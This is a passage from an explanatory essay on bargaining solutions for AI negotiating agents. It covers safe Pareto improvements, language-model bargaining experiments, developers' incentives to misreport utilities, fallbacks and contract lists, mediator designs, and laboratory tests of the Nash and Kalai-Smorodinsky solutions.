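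Each country appoints a representative, who can either demand the desert or give it up. By default, both representatives have armies, and if both demand the desert, there is a war. The countries can't predict what their representatives will do. But they can jointly order them to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war, for example by tying their pay to the scores in the middle column:

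| | Countries' payoffs with armies | Representatives' scores without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first country demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives' scores are the same as before, so they should make the same choices. A representative who would have given up the desert still does, but if both demand it, the countries avoid a war. The countries don't have to agree on who deserves the desert. Each country's order must apply only if the other gives the same order, because otherwise a country could leave itself undefended and its neighbour's army could invade.

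Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option if another is better for them whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect how the representatives play. They also assume that the representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scales of the utilities.

The assumption about scales is questionable for agents that compare gains. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends safe Pareto improvements to principals who can pay each other. In one of its examples, a game of Chicken, the payoffs are (6, 1) if only agent 1 dares and (1, 5) if only agent 2 does. The improvement rescales agent 1's payoffs, so that (1, 5) becomes (2, 5) and (6, 1) stays the same.

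A utilitarian agent prefers (6, 1) in the original game because its total is 7 and the other outcome's is 6. In the new game both totals are 7, so the agent has no reason to hold out for (6, 1), and agent 1's principal could end up with 2 points instead of 6. The change is therefore safe for agents whose bargaining is scale invariant but may not be safe for utilitarian ones. The desert example avoids this problem because the representatives' scores don't change.

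DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply the idea to programs that can read each other's source code. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies. If the result is wasteful and both accept the same improvement on it, they adopt that improvement. Otherwise, they follow their original strategies. For example, two parties that would have fought over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war.

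The programs might still disagree about which improvement to adopt. To reduce this problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a set of outcomes that can depend on the other program's set. They prove that, under certain assumptions, neither side expects to lose by being willing to accept at least a fallback that gives each side the worst payoff it could get from any Pareto-optimal agreement. Offering this fallback shouldn't encourage the other side to bargain harder, since no Pareto-optimal agreement would give it less.

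In the concert game, the fallback is again 2 points for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. But in the chip problem the fallback gives both sides nothing, because one Pareto-optimal agreement gives all the chips to A and another gives them all to B. To get a better fallback, the principals would first have to rule out extreme divisions. If they agreed that each side should get between 40 and 60 chips, the fallback would be 40 chips each. Safe Pareto improvements may therefore achieve little without some prior agreement about fairness in an ordinary commercial negotiation, where failure only means no deal. They can help more when failure would destroy something, as in the war over the desert.

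The proof assumes that the programs can read each other's code exactly, that the principals choose them independently, and that each principal is certain the other side won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where all three researchers worked, lists these assumptions among the open problems in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The Center also says the algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

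Making failed bargaining less harmful can also tempt developers to make larger demands. If a clash no longer means war, a developer may tell its agent to ask for 60% of a resource instead of 50%, and a partner that expects this may refuse to take part. One condition the Center on Long-Term Risk is considering would require an agent to make the same demands as it would if its partner had refused to take part. To check this, the partner would need to know what the agent would have demanded if the partner had refused.

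Even if the principals accept all these conditions, they may not agree on how to share the benefits. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Safe improvements were available much more often when payments were allowed, but payments also tended to make the remaining bargaining problem harder, because they let the principals shift benefits between them.

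### Language-model agents

Language models can explain their standards to each other, so they might resolve disagreements that the amTFT agents could not. Several recent experiments offer only indirect evidence on this, because they vary how much an agent cares about fairness instead of giving two agents conflicting standards.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that 69.4% of 1,080 negotiations between language models acting for vehicles ended in agreement. Agreement was generally more common in fairness-oriented settings than when both sides had aggressive goals. *Sharing the Road* (2026) covers 135 negotiations over road space between automated and human-driven vehicles. When only one side had a fairness goal, the effect depended on which side had it. Some models also had knowledge about traffic, which let them interpret fairness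 as accommodating different safety needs instead of simply giving up space. Two developers who both tell their agents to "be fair" may therefore end up with different standards without knowing it.

The hospital-triage negotiations in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) come somewhat closer to testing normative disagreement, since one agent follows an explicit ethical framework. But its partner has either no added framework or a deliberately biased one, so the design doesn't show what happens when both sides have a defensible position.

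Models that share a default standard can avoid deadlock but still waste resources. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The agents were working on projects with different needs, so an unequal division would often have produced a better joint result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split resources equally most often, in 15.9% of rounds, and GPT-5 Mini least often, in 10.7%. Asking about each other's needs might have helped the agents more than adding another standard of fairness.

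Some models may also be too flexible already. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that update probabilities as they learn) in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents often rejected offers, and people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, but the language models accepted most offers. A partner that knows this can ask for more than its fair share with little risk of refusal. Learning to reject some offers is probably more urgent for such a model than accepting more standards of fairness.

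## What a developer can gain by choosing the utility function

A developer can use an agent's utility function, as well as its standard of fairness, to get a better deal. The simplest trick, multiplying B's points by 10, changes nothing under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions because they are scale-invariant, though it moves the equal-gains and utilitarian solutions a long way. Even under the scale-invariant rules, a developer can gain by choosing the agent's attitude to risk, its disagreement payoff, or the list of agreements its utility function covers.

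### Attitude to risk

Suppose A's utility is its number of chips and B's is the square root of its number of chips. As we saw earlier, B then gets 33.3 chips under the Nash solution and 38.2 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, instead of 50.

At an even split, one more chip raises A's utility by 2%, but losing that chip lowers B's by only about 1%, because B's utility is a square root and changes by about half the percentage that its chips do. Moving chips to A therefore raises the Nash product until A has twice as many as B. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same percentage of their best possible utility. An even split gives B 71% and A only 50%, so chips move from B to A until both have 61.8%.

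B's developer can avoid this by reporting one point per chip, which describes an agent that is indifferent to risk. Kıbrıs works out the resulting game for the tariff negotiation. In chips, B's share under the Nash solution is:

| | B reports a straight line | B reports a square root |
|---|---|---|
| A reports a straight line | 50 | 33.3 |
| A reports a square root | 66.7 | 50 |

A and B each get more chips by reporting a linear utility function, whatever the other reports. Even a risk-averse agent prefers more chips to fewer, so both developers have this incentive however risk-averse their agents really are.

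The general theorem mentioned earlier, that both solutions favour a side whose opponent is more risk-averse, comes from Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981). As Rausser and Simon stress in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016), the opponent must be more risk-averse over the whole range of outcomes. The theorem applies to bargaining over riskless outcomes, such as a division of chips.

Suppose two sides bargain under the Nash solution, everyone knows how each side ranks the certain outcomes, and each side may report only a concave utility function, which is straight or flattens out as the payoff grows. A side can then never do better than to report the least concave function that fits its ranking. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) credits this result to Kannai (1977) and to Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*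 (1979). With a single good, the least concave function is a straight line for both sides, and they divide the good equally.

### Claiming to love risk

Appearing fond of risk might benefit B even more than appearing indifferent to it. Suppose B reports a utility equal to the square of its number of chips. If the mediator considers only fixed divisions, with no lotteries, B gets 66.7 chips under the Nash solution and 61.8 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Reporting the tenth power instead would give B 90.9 chips under the Nash solution.

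Allowing lotteries removes this gain. With squared utility, B prefers a coin toss for all 100 chips to a certain 50, and A is indifferent. The even split is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal, and both rules select the coin toss. B's expected share is 50 chips, the same as if it had reported linear utility. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, note that the Nash solution also selects this coin toss when both sides are risk-loving to any degree.

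The claim can even backfire. If B's principal really has square-root utility, the coin toss is worth only 25 certain chips to it, less than the 33.3 it would have received from an honest report. But a mediator that won't use lotteries should accept only concave reports, or developers will compete to report ever steeper curves.

### When caution costs nothing or even helps

Rausser and Simon argue that the link between boldness and good terms is fragile, because the only risk aversion that matters under the Nash solution is aversion to gambles that might end in a breakdown or a bad deal. Suppose B's agent gets 1 point for each of its first 40 chips, and 40 + 20 × ln(x/40) points in total for any larger number x. Above 40 chips, this agent is more risk-averse than the square-root agent. Yet the Nash solution gives it 40 chips instead of 33.3, because it values each of the first 40 chips equally.

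The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives this agent 36.8 chips, slightly fewer than the square-root agent's 38.2. But Rausser and Simon prove that, for any typical risk-averse agent, another agent gets more from every opponent under both rules, even though it is more cautious about every gamble that excludes the very worst outcomes. A developer could therefore build an agent that looks cautious in most tests and takes more risk only when negotiations might fail.

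*Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that caution can also be an advantage when an agreement might leave a side worse off than no deal. Suppose A and B can run a joint job that fails half the time. If it succeeds, they divide 100 chips, and if it fails, B loses 20 chips of its own. If B is neutral about risk, the Nash solution gives it 60 chips. If B's agent counts each lost chip as three, its share rises to 80, because A has to compensate it for the risk. The developer therefore needs to know whether the agreement is risky before choosing how cautious the agent should look.

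The standard result also assumes that the agents maximise expected utility, which uses one curve to represent both dislike of gambles and the falling value of extra chips. A mediator that receives a square-root function therefore can't tell whether B dislikes gambles or has less use for its fiftieth chip than for its first. Volij and Winter study a different theory, in which attitude to risk changes how people weigh probabilities but not how they value money. If two people are both averse to risk in this sense, making one of them more averse doesn't change the Nash division.

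### Several goods

When the agents share several goods, developers can also lie about which ones their agents want, as B did in the cluster example. No single report is best against every report the other side might make. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, lets two agents report any increasing, concave utility function, along with a rule for breaking ties. For a class of solutions that includes Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, he shows that both sides can lie and still end up at a competitive equilibrium from equal budgets under their true utilities.

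In the cluster example, the equilibrium prices were 63.8 tokens for tonight, 51.1 for tomorrow and 85.1 for the weekend, or 200 in total. Suppose A reports these prices as its points. Both solutions give A at least half of its reported points, so B's share can't cost more than 100 tokens, whatever B reports. The best share B can get for 100 tokens is its equilibrium share, which is the weekend and 29% of tomorrow. If B also reports the prices as its points, every division that costs each side 100 tokens is tied, and the tie-breaking rule can select the equilibrium division. The same reasoning applies to A, so neither can gain by changing its report.

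Kıbrıs warns that misreporting can also lead to outcomes that aren't Pareto-optimal. But he shows that when two agents divide or exchange private goods, stable pairs of straight-line reports always lead to competitive equilibria. He extends this result to larger groups if every agent prefers having some of each good to having none of one. This gives a mediator some reason to accept only straight-line reports.

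### Fallbacks

Suppose B's developer claims that if the talks fail, B can get 20 chips from another supplier. The mediator sets aside 20 chips for B and divides the other 80 evenly, so B gets 60. If each agent gets 1 point per chip, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions all give this division. Scale invariance doesn't protect against such a claim, because the claim changes B's disagreement payoff but not its payoffs from the possible agreements.

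B gets half a chip more for each chip it adds to its claimed fallback, so claiming a fallback of 90 would get it 95 chips. A false fallback is therefore more dangerous than a false attitude to risk, which gets B at most 50 chips if A reports a linear utility function and the mediator uses lotteries.

It's worse when both sides exaggerate. If A claims a fallback of a chips and B claims b, B gets 50 + (b − a)/2 chips, as long as the claims add up to no more than 100. If they add up to more, the mediator finds no acceptable agreement and both sides get nothing. B's best claim is therefore 100 − a, which gets it 100 − a chips. Likewise, A's best claim is 30 if B claims 70, and 50 if B claims 50. The claims then function as demands, and the bargaining rule no longer affects who gets what.

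Developers can also change what actually happens if the talks fail. Treutlein discusses Nash's 1953 version of the problem, in which each side chooses what it would do without an agreement to strengthen its position. If B can credibly threaten to make A lose 20 chips without losing any itself, B gets 60 chips, as if it had a fallback of 20. If B would lose 10 chips by carrying out the threat, it gets 55. Treutlein shows that bargaining under such threats can lead to worse outcomes than if both sides had simply pursued their own interests.

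A developer can also lose chips this way. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers got a reward of −0.3 for failing to make a deal, on a scale where the best contract was worth 1. If B's agent had this reward in the chip problem, with 100 chips worth 1, a Nash mediator that took it literally would give B only 35 chips. The mediator would treat a penalty that encourages the agent to close deals during training as a real loss to B if there were no deal.

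### The list of possible agreements

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a developer can gain by removing agreements that nobody expected to sign. We saw that B loses chips if it can use at most 60, and it gains chips if A has that limit instead. Suppose B's developer controls the software that transfers the chips, and the software can't send A more than 60. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then gives B 62.5 chips, while the Nash solution still gives it 50.

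The Nash solution protects A only if the agreement it would have selected is still available. If the software can't send A more than 40 chips, B gets 60 under the Nash solution and 71.4 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Developers can also gain by saying that their systems don't support a particular contract. Consider the three fixed contracts from earlier, with gains of (9, 4), (5, 6) and (2, 10). The version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution that works without lotteries selects (5, 6). If A's developer says that its system doesn't support the third contract, B's best gain falls from 10 to 6, and the rule selects (9, 4). Ruling out a contract that would not have been selected anyway raises A's gain from 5 to 9. The Nash solution selects (9, 4) with or without the third contract. But under that rule B's developer has a motive to say that its own system doesn't support the first contract,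 which would move the selection to (5, 6).

In principle, full monotonicity prevents this, because it means removing agreements never helps anyone. But the equal-gains solution is fully monotonic only if the mediator is willing to waste chips. If A can take at most 40 chips and each chip is worth 1 point, a strict equal-gains mediator gives each side 40 and discards the other 20. If the mediator gives those 20 to B instead, B gains from the limit.

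### Lying about an agent and building a different one

In most of these cases, B's developer could either send the mediator a false description of the agent or build an agent that fits the description. Suppose B's principal has square-root utility. If the agent has the same utility but the developer reports a linear one, the mediator can expose the lie by offering the agent lotteries. If the developer instead builds a risk-neutral agent, it will pass this test, and the principal will still get 50 chips instead of 33.3.

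Economists call this strategic delegation. A principal appoints a negotiator whose preferences differ from its own, because the other side then has to accommodate the negotiator's preferences. This works only if the other side believes the negotiator has those preferences and the principal cannot overrule the negotiator later. Both conditions are hard to meet with a human negotiator, who can pretend to be stubborn and can always ask the principal for new instructions. They are easier to meet with software if the other side can test it and the developer gives up the power to change it during the talks.

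The drawback is that an agent acts on the preferences it is given, even when they differ from its principal's. An agent that is indifferent to risk would give up 50 certain chips for a 51% chance of 100, which is worth only 26 certain chips to a principal with square-root utility. An agent that treats no deal as worth 20 chips will turn down 15, even if its principal has no other supplier. The saboteurs in the freight-depot experiment were an extreme case, because their no-deal payoff was higher than any agreement could give them.

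If both principals have square-root utility and both build agents that are indifferent to risk, each principal gets 50 chips. They would have got the same with honest agents, but these agents also take gambles that the principals would dislike.

### Agent design as a game

In their 2026 position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of an agent as a game that the principals play before the agents meet. They argue that a platform should influence this game as well as the negotiation.

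In the first example, each of two principals chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. The tool makes the agreement more valuable but also shifts bargaining power to the second principal. Both end up choosing cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23.

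If the platform bans the tool, both principals still choose cheap models, and the payoffs are 4.62 for the first principal and 3.85 for the second. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second principal is slightly worse off. The ban is an improvement if only the total counts, but the second principal could reasonably object to it.

A platform can also change the principals' choices by promising a bonus that it never has to pay. In another example, two principals choose between ordinary language and a structured protocol for their agents' messages. They get (5, 3) if both choose language, (3, 5) if both choose the protocol, and −2 each if they choose differently. The platform promises a bonus worth 8 to any principal who chooses language while the other chooses the protocol. Language is then better for each principal whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform pays nothing.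 The promise also determines which principal gets 5 and which gets 3. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a platform that wants to be fair could pick the format by coin toss and recommend it to both.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also test mediation on data from bargaining between 13 language models, all now old, which took turns making offers under dozens of market conditions. They treat each pair of models' average payoffs as the result of choosing that pair. Without mediation, the only stable pair is Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with payoffs of 0.047 and 0.026.

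If the platform allows only Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, the total payoff rises by about 11%. If it also allows Flash, a second stable pair appears whose total is lower than with no restriction, so the platform would need to know the payoffs before writing the rule. A more flexible scheme recommends a pair of models at random, using carefully chosen probabilities, and gives the principals vouchers only if both follow the recommendation. This raises the total by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original total.

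These results show that a platform could gain a lot by influencing the choice of agents, but they come from calculations on a table of averages, and no principal responded to a voucher. The principals in the model choose between finished products rather than utility functions, so the results don't measure how much a developer could gain by changing its agent's attitude to risk. Adding up the payoffs also assumes that they are comparable.

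### Early commitment, checks and inspection

A platform could require developers to register their agents' utility functions before they know whom the agents will meet. This makes it harder to tailor a lie to a particular partner, which is how B profited in the cluster example. Developers would still have a motive to report a straight-line utility function, because that report is best against every partner.

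Early registration also makes false fallbacks riskier. Suppose B has no fallback, and its partner has an honestly reported fallback of either 0 or 60 chips, with equal probability. If B is honest, it gets 50 chips from the first kind of partner and 20 from the second, for an average of 35. If B's developer sees the partner's report first, it can claim a fallback of 100 against the first kind and 40 against the second, which gets B 70 on average. If the developer has to commit in advance, its best claim is 40, which gets B 55 on average. Registration has to be secret as well as early, because a developer that publicly registers a high claim first can force the other to settle for what remains.

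Independent checks address false fallbacks more directly. The mediator could count a fallback only if B shows a signed offer from the other supplier, and use 0 otherwise. But B may still pay for a real alternative that it never plans to use. If an offer of 20 chips costs 5 chips to obtain, B ends up with 55 instead of 50, and the 5 chips are wasted. The checks also don't remove the gain from threats. A threat that B can carry out would pass them, so the platform would have to ban such threats.

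A mediator that inspects the agent catches lies about its attitude to risk and about which goods it wants. The mediator can offer the agent choices between lotteries, including some that risk a breakdown, since Rausser and Simon show that these matter most. A language model may give less reliable answers, because its choices can depend on how the mediator words the question. Inspection also does not help against an agent that really has the advantageous preferences. It may even make strategic delegation more attractive, because it proves to the other side that the preferences are real.

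To remove that gain, the mediator would need evidence about the principal, such as how it handles similar risks in the rest of its business. Alternatively, the mediator could not ask about risk and treat every chip as worth the same. Developers would then gain nothing by lying about risk or building a bolder agent, and the result would be the same equal division they would have reached by misreporting. A principal that really dislikes risk does better under this policy than under the Nash solution with honest reports, which seems fair because disliking risk is a poor reason to give someone fewer chips.

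None of these measures stops developers from removing agreements. To prevent that, the platform should draw up the list itself and ask for evidence when a developer says its system can't carry out an agreement on it.

### Bargaining from preferred directions

The mediator can also use a rule that doesn't require knowing how much an agent values an outcome. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*. The rule uses each agent's preferred outcome and, for any proposal, the direction in which the agent would most like to move. The mediator can work out both by repeatedly asking whether the agent prefers a new proposal to the current one.

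The mediator starts with any proposal and adds up the agents' directions, weighting each by the proposal's distance from that agent's preferred outcome. It then moves the proposal a little in the resulting direction and repeats. If the first proposal gives B 30 of the 100 chips, A pulls towards 0 with a weight of 30 and B pulls towards 100 with a weight of 70, so B's share rises until it reaches 50. Without the weights, the two pulls would cancel out at any division and the proposal would never move.

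The result is the same whether B's utility is its number of chips, the square root of that number or its square, since B wants to move in the same direction in each case. The developer therefore gains nothing by choosing the agent's attitude to risk, whether by lying about it or by building it in. This also protects against accidental errors in the utility function. Gupta and colleagues point out that utility functions learned from human comparisons, or written by hand as training rewards, can rank outcomes correctly but misstate how much better one is than another.

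For the same reason, no method that uses only directions can always find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Changing B's utility from a straight line to a square root changes those solutions but not the directions.

An older theorem seems to rule out such a method. According to Kıbrıs, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that if a rule for two sides is unaffected by every change that preserves the order of a side's payoffs, it must either let one side dictate or always select disagreement. In the chip problem, if x is the fraction of the chips that B gets, the payoffs are 1 − x for A and x for B. Changing them to 1 − √x and √x preserves how both sides rank the divisions. The payoffs still add up to 1, so the set of possible payoffs is the same, and a rule that depends only on payoffs must select the same pair as before. But if that pair was (½, ½), B now gets a quarter of the chips instead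 of half, which contradicts the requirement that the change not affect the outcome. Only the extreme divisions and disagreement avoid this contradiction.

The theorem doesn't apply to Gupta and colleagues' method, because the method uses distances measured in chips as well as the agents' preferences. Its result therefore still depends on a choice of units. Suppose a buyer's preferred price is $100 and a seller's is $400. The method chooses $250 if the program records prices in dollars, but $200 if it records their logarithms. The method is still an improvement if the platform chooses the units before it knows who will use them.

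In one experiment, ten simulated agents chose positions on a plane, each preferring to be near some of the others and far from the rest. When Gupta and colleagues squared the costs of half the agents while preserving their signs, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions shifted in those agents' favour, but the direction-based solution stayed the same. In another experiment, ten simulated investors chose a shared portfolio by answering only comparison questions. Even with few questions, the median result was closer to the method's exact answer than the starting portfolio was, though that is an easy standard to meet. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) applies the method to training one model on several tasks, treating each task as an agent. This is a useful test of the method's resistance to distorted scales, but it doesn't involve developers with a motive to lie.

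The method doesn't use disagreement payoffs, so claiming a false fallback gains nothing. It also ignores real fallbacks, so an agent that could get 60 chips elsewhere would refuse the 50 it was offered. Removing agreements also has a large effect if it changes an agent's preferred outcome. If B can take at most 60 chips, the process gives B 30, compared with 37.5 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

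Developers can also lie about which outcome their agent prefers. This doesn't help in the chip problem, because each agent already wants everything. But suppose two agents share a cluster and must decide what percentage of it to keep in reserve. A prefers 20% and B prefers 60%, so the method gives 40%. If B's developer claims that B prefers 100%, the method gives 60%, which is B's true preference.

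## How people bargain in the laboratory

Nash offered his solution partly as a prediction of the agreement two rational people would reach if they bargained freely. Economists have tested it and rival solutions by giving pairs of people something to divide and recording what they agree on. They can also use these experiments to test scale invariance directly, by doubling the value of each chip to one player and seeing whether the players then divide the chips differently.

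### Face-to-face bargaining

Nydegger and Owen published one of the simplest tests in 1975. As Roth and Malouf describe it, each of 30 pairs of undergraduates sat at a table and bargained once. Both players knew how much money each of them would get from every outcome.

Ten pairs each had a dollar to split and would get nothing if they failed to agree. All ten chose 50 cents each. Another ten pairs had the same task, but one player could receive at most 60 cents. This is the capped chip problem from earlier sections, in cents. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give the capped player 37.5 cents, and the Nash solution would still give 50. All ten pairs again chose 50 cents each, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires.

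The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. If utility is money, this is the original dollar game with both players' payoffs rescaled. The Nash solution therefore gives each player 30 chips, worth 30 cents to one and 60 cents to the other. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the player with the 1-cent chips and 20 to the other, so each got 40 cents.

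These results clearly contradict scale invariance, but it's a little suspicious that all the pairs in each group did exactly the same thing. Roth and Malouf point out that people feel strong social pressure when they bargain face to face. With about a dollar at stake, the players may have cared more about how they looked to each other than about the money. Nydegger and Owen also assumed that every extra cent is worth the same to a player. If it isn't, doubling the value of a chip may do more than rescale that player's utility, and the prediction of 30 chips each no longer follows.

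### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf avoided the second problem in an experiment published in 1979. Their players divided lottery tickets instead of money. Each player had a personal lottery with a large and a small prize, and each ticket gave a 1% chance of the large one. A player with 40 tickets had a 40% chance of the large prize and otherwise got the small one. If a pair failed to agree, both players got their small prizes, which were zero in this experiment.

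The method works because the von Neumann-Morgenstern procedure measures utility with lotteries between a best and a worst outcome, and every agreement here is such a lottery. If we set the utility of the large prize at 1 and the small prize at 0, 40 tickets have a utility of 0.4. This is true for both cautious players and gamblers, whether the large prize is $1 or $1,000. The experimenters can therefore calculate both players' utilities without knowing how either values money, and changing a prize only changes the zero and unit of that player's scale.

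Each player played four games in random order against different opponents. They sat at separate computer terminals and could type messages, but they didn't know who their opponents were. In two of the games, both large prizes were $1. In the other two, player 1's prize was $1.25 and player 2's was $3.75. One game of each type limited player 2 to 60 of the 100 tickets. In 11 pairs, both players knew both prizes, and in eight pairs, each player knew only their own.

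The Nash solution gives each player 50 tickets in all four games. To equalise expected winnings when the prizes differ, player 1 would need 75 tickets and player 2 would need 25, a gap of 50. These were the average gaps:

| Game | Both players knew both prizes | Each player knew only their own |
|---|---|---|
| Both prizes $1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both prizes $1, player 2 limited to 60 tickets | 1.9 | −1.3 |
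| Prizes of $1.25 and $3.75 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| Prizes of $1.25 and $3.75, player 2 limited to 60 tickets | 21.6 | 2.5 |

In the third game, players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost evenly, as Nash predicted. Players who knew both prizes went about two-thirds of the way from an even split to equal expected winnings. Under Nash's theory, knowing the other player's prize should have made no difference, because players in both conditions could already tell each other's utilities from the tickets, and the theory uses no other information.

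The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does no better. It predicts a gap of 25 tickets in both of the games with a limit and no gap in the others. The average gap of 21.6 is close to 25, but the gap was larger without the limit, where the solution predicts none.

These averages come from only 19 pairs, so they are not very precise, and when the prizes differed, agreements varied a lot among pairs who knew both prizes. The lottery method also assumes that players care only about their own lotteries. If player 1 resents an opponent who stands to win three times as much, player 1's utility depends on more than the number of tickets. A defender of Nash could say that such players were still maximising the product of gains, in utilities that include a dislike of inequality. Roth and Malouf reply that a bargaining theory must use utilities that someone can measure separately from the bargaining. No experiment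 could count against the theory if theorists could adjust the utilities afterwards to fit whatever the players agreed.

### Dividing chips of hidden value

When players didn't know each other's prizes, they may have been following a scale-invariant rule, or they may have split the tickets evenly because tickets were all they could compare. Both explanations predict 50 tickets each, so the 1979 results fit either one. Roth and Malouf therefore ran another 184 games for their 1982 paper, with players bargaining over chips they could exchange for money.

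In half the games, the players divided 100 chips in the ordinary way. In the other half, each chip for player 2 meant two fewer for player 1, so player 1 could get up to 150 chips and player 2 up to 75. This is the ordinary game with player 1's chips multiplied by 1.5 and player 2's by 0.75. A scale-invariant rule that selects 50 chips each in the ordinary game must therefore select 75 for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2 in the uneven one. Both players could see this change of scale, even if they didn't know what the other's chips were worth.

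Each chip was worth 1 cent to player 1 and either 1 or 3 cents to player 2. The players had 12 minutes to exchange proposals and messages. A monitor stopped any message that revealed who a player was or, in the games with hidden values, what the chips were worth.

When both players knew that each chip was worth 1 cent to player 1 and 3 cents to player 2, player 1 got on average 35 to 37 more chips than player 2 in the ordinary games and 45 to 52 more in the uneven ones. Equal money would have required gaps of 50 and 60 chips. Of the 41 Pareto-optimal agreements in this condition, 37 were between equal chips and equal money. Knowing the values had much the same effect as in the lottery experiment.

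When each player knew only the value of their own chips, the average gap was never more than about 7 chips, even in the uneven games, where scale invariance requires 37.5. Most pairs in those games took 50 chips each. So scale invariance failed even when the players couldn't compare money, because they compared chips instead. The Nash solution's apparent success in 1979 probably had the same cause.

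Only seven of the 184 games ended without an agreement, and 164 of the 177 agreements were Pareto-optimal. However, the computer calculated the monetary value of every proposal for the players, so they could find an equal split of the money more easily than they could in most real negotiations.

Roth and Malouf also tested whether people would waste lottery tickets to make their shares equal. In one game, player 1 could have up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, and neither player's tickets reduced the other's. Of 19 pairs, 17 took all the tickets they could and only one chose 30 each. In another game, the players had 90 tickets to divide and player 2 could have at most 40. Ten of 19 pairs chose 50 for player 1 and 40 for player 2, one chose 40 each, four made other agreements and four failed to agree.

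Most people therefore equalised their shares only as far as they could without waste, which is how the equal-gains solution works. The Nash solution makes the same predictions in these two games. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give about 62 and 28 tickets in the second game, and no pair chose that.

Roth continued this line of research with Keith Murnighan in *The role of information in bargaining* (1982). In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) cite it as one of several experiments that found a bias towards equal payoffs, and add that the bias seems to depend on what bargainers know about their own and each other's payoffs.

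### Dividing 150 hens

Navarro and Veszteg's own experiment covered a much wider range of situations. The 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, most of them students, played owners of virtual chicken farms and earned one euro cent (Paris) or one yen (Tokyo) per egg. In each round, anonymous pairs had five minutes to divide 150 hens by exchanging offers and messages.

The 12 situations differed in how many eggs each farmer's hens laid and how many hens each farmer would get if the talks failed. In some, one farmer also paid a 66% tax on earnings above a limit. Both farmers could see all these facts, and an on-screen calculator showed what each would earn from any division.

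The pairs reached agreement in 86% of cases, and 99% of the agreements used all the hens. The results in the two cities were very similar. When the two farms were identical, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally, and 90 of those took the full 75 hens each. In another situation, one farmer's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, and both farmers had a fallback of 30 hens. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still give each farmer 75 hens, but the most common agreement gave 100 hens to the farmer whose hens laid one egg and 50 to the other, so that both sold 100 eggs.

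Across all the situations, a farmer whose hens laid an extra egg ended up with about 16 fewer hens, other things being equal. Scale invariance requires the number of hens to stay the same, so Navarro and Veszteg reject it.

The taxes tested two other axioms. Most of the taxes applied only to agreements that people rarely made, and these had little effect on earnings, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. In two situations, the tax applied to the agreements people usually made, and the taxed farmer earned over 10 cents or yen less, which fits the weaker monotonicity axiom.

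### Equal division and deal-me-out

Navarro and Veszteg compared the agreements with six solutions, including two based on equal payoffs. The equal-division solution gives both sides the same final payoff, whatever they would get without a deal. The deal-me-out solution does the same unless one side would do better by walking away, in which case that side gets its disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest.

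Suppose one farmer has a fallback of 90 hens that lay two eggs each, and the other has a fallback of 30 hens that lay one each. Without a deal, they would get 180 and 30 eggs. Equal division gives them 100 each, so the first farmer would lose 80 by agreeing. Deal-me-out gives them 180 and 60, the equal-gains solution gives them 200 and 50, and the Nash solution gives them 210 and 45.

The table shows how far, on average, each solution was from the actual agreements, and how often it predicted them exactly. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the solutions often coincide.

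| Solution | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43.0% |
| Equal gains | 15.2 | 24.4% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 12.7% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 27.7% |
| Equal division | 20.6 | 45.5% |
| Payoffs proportional to fallbacks | 23.0 | 19.3% |

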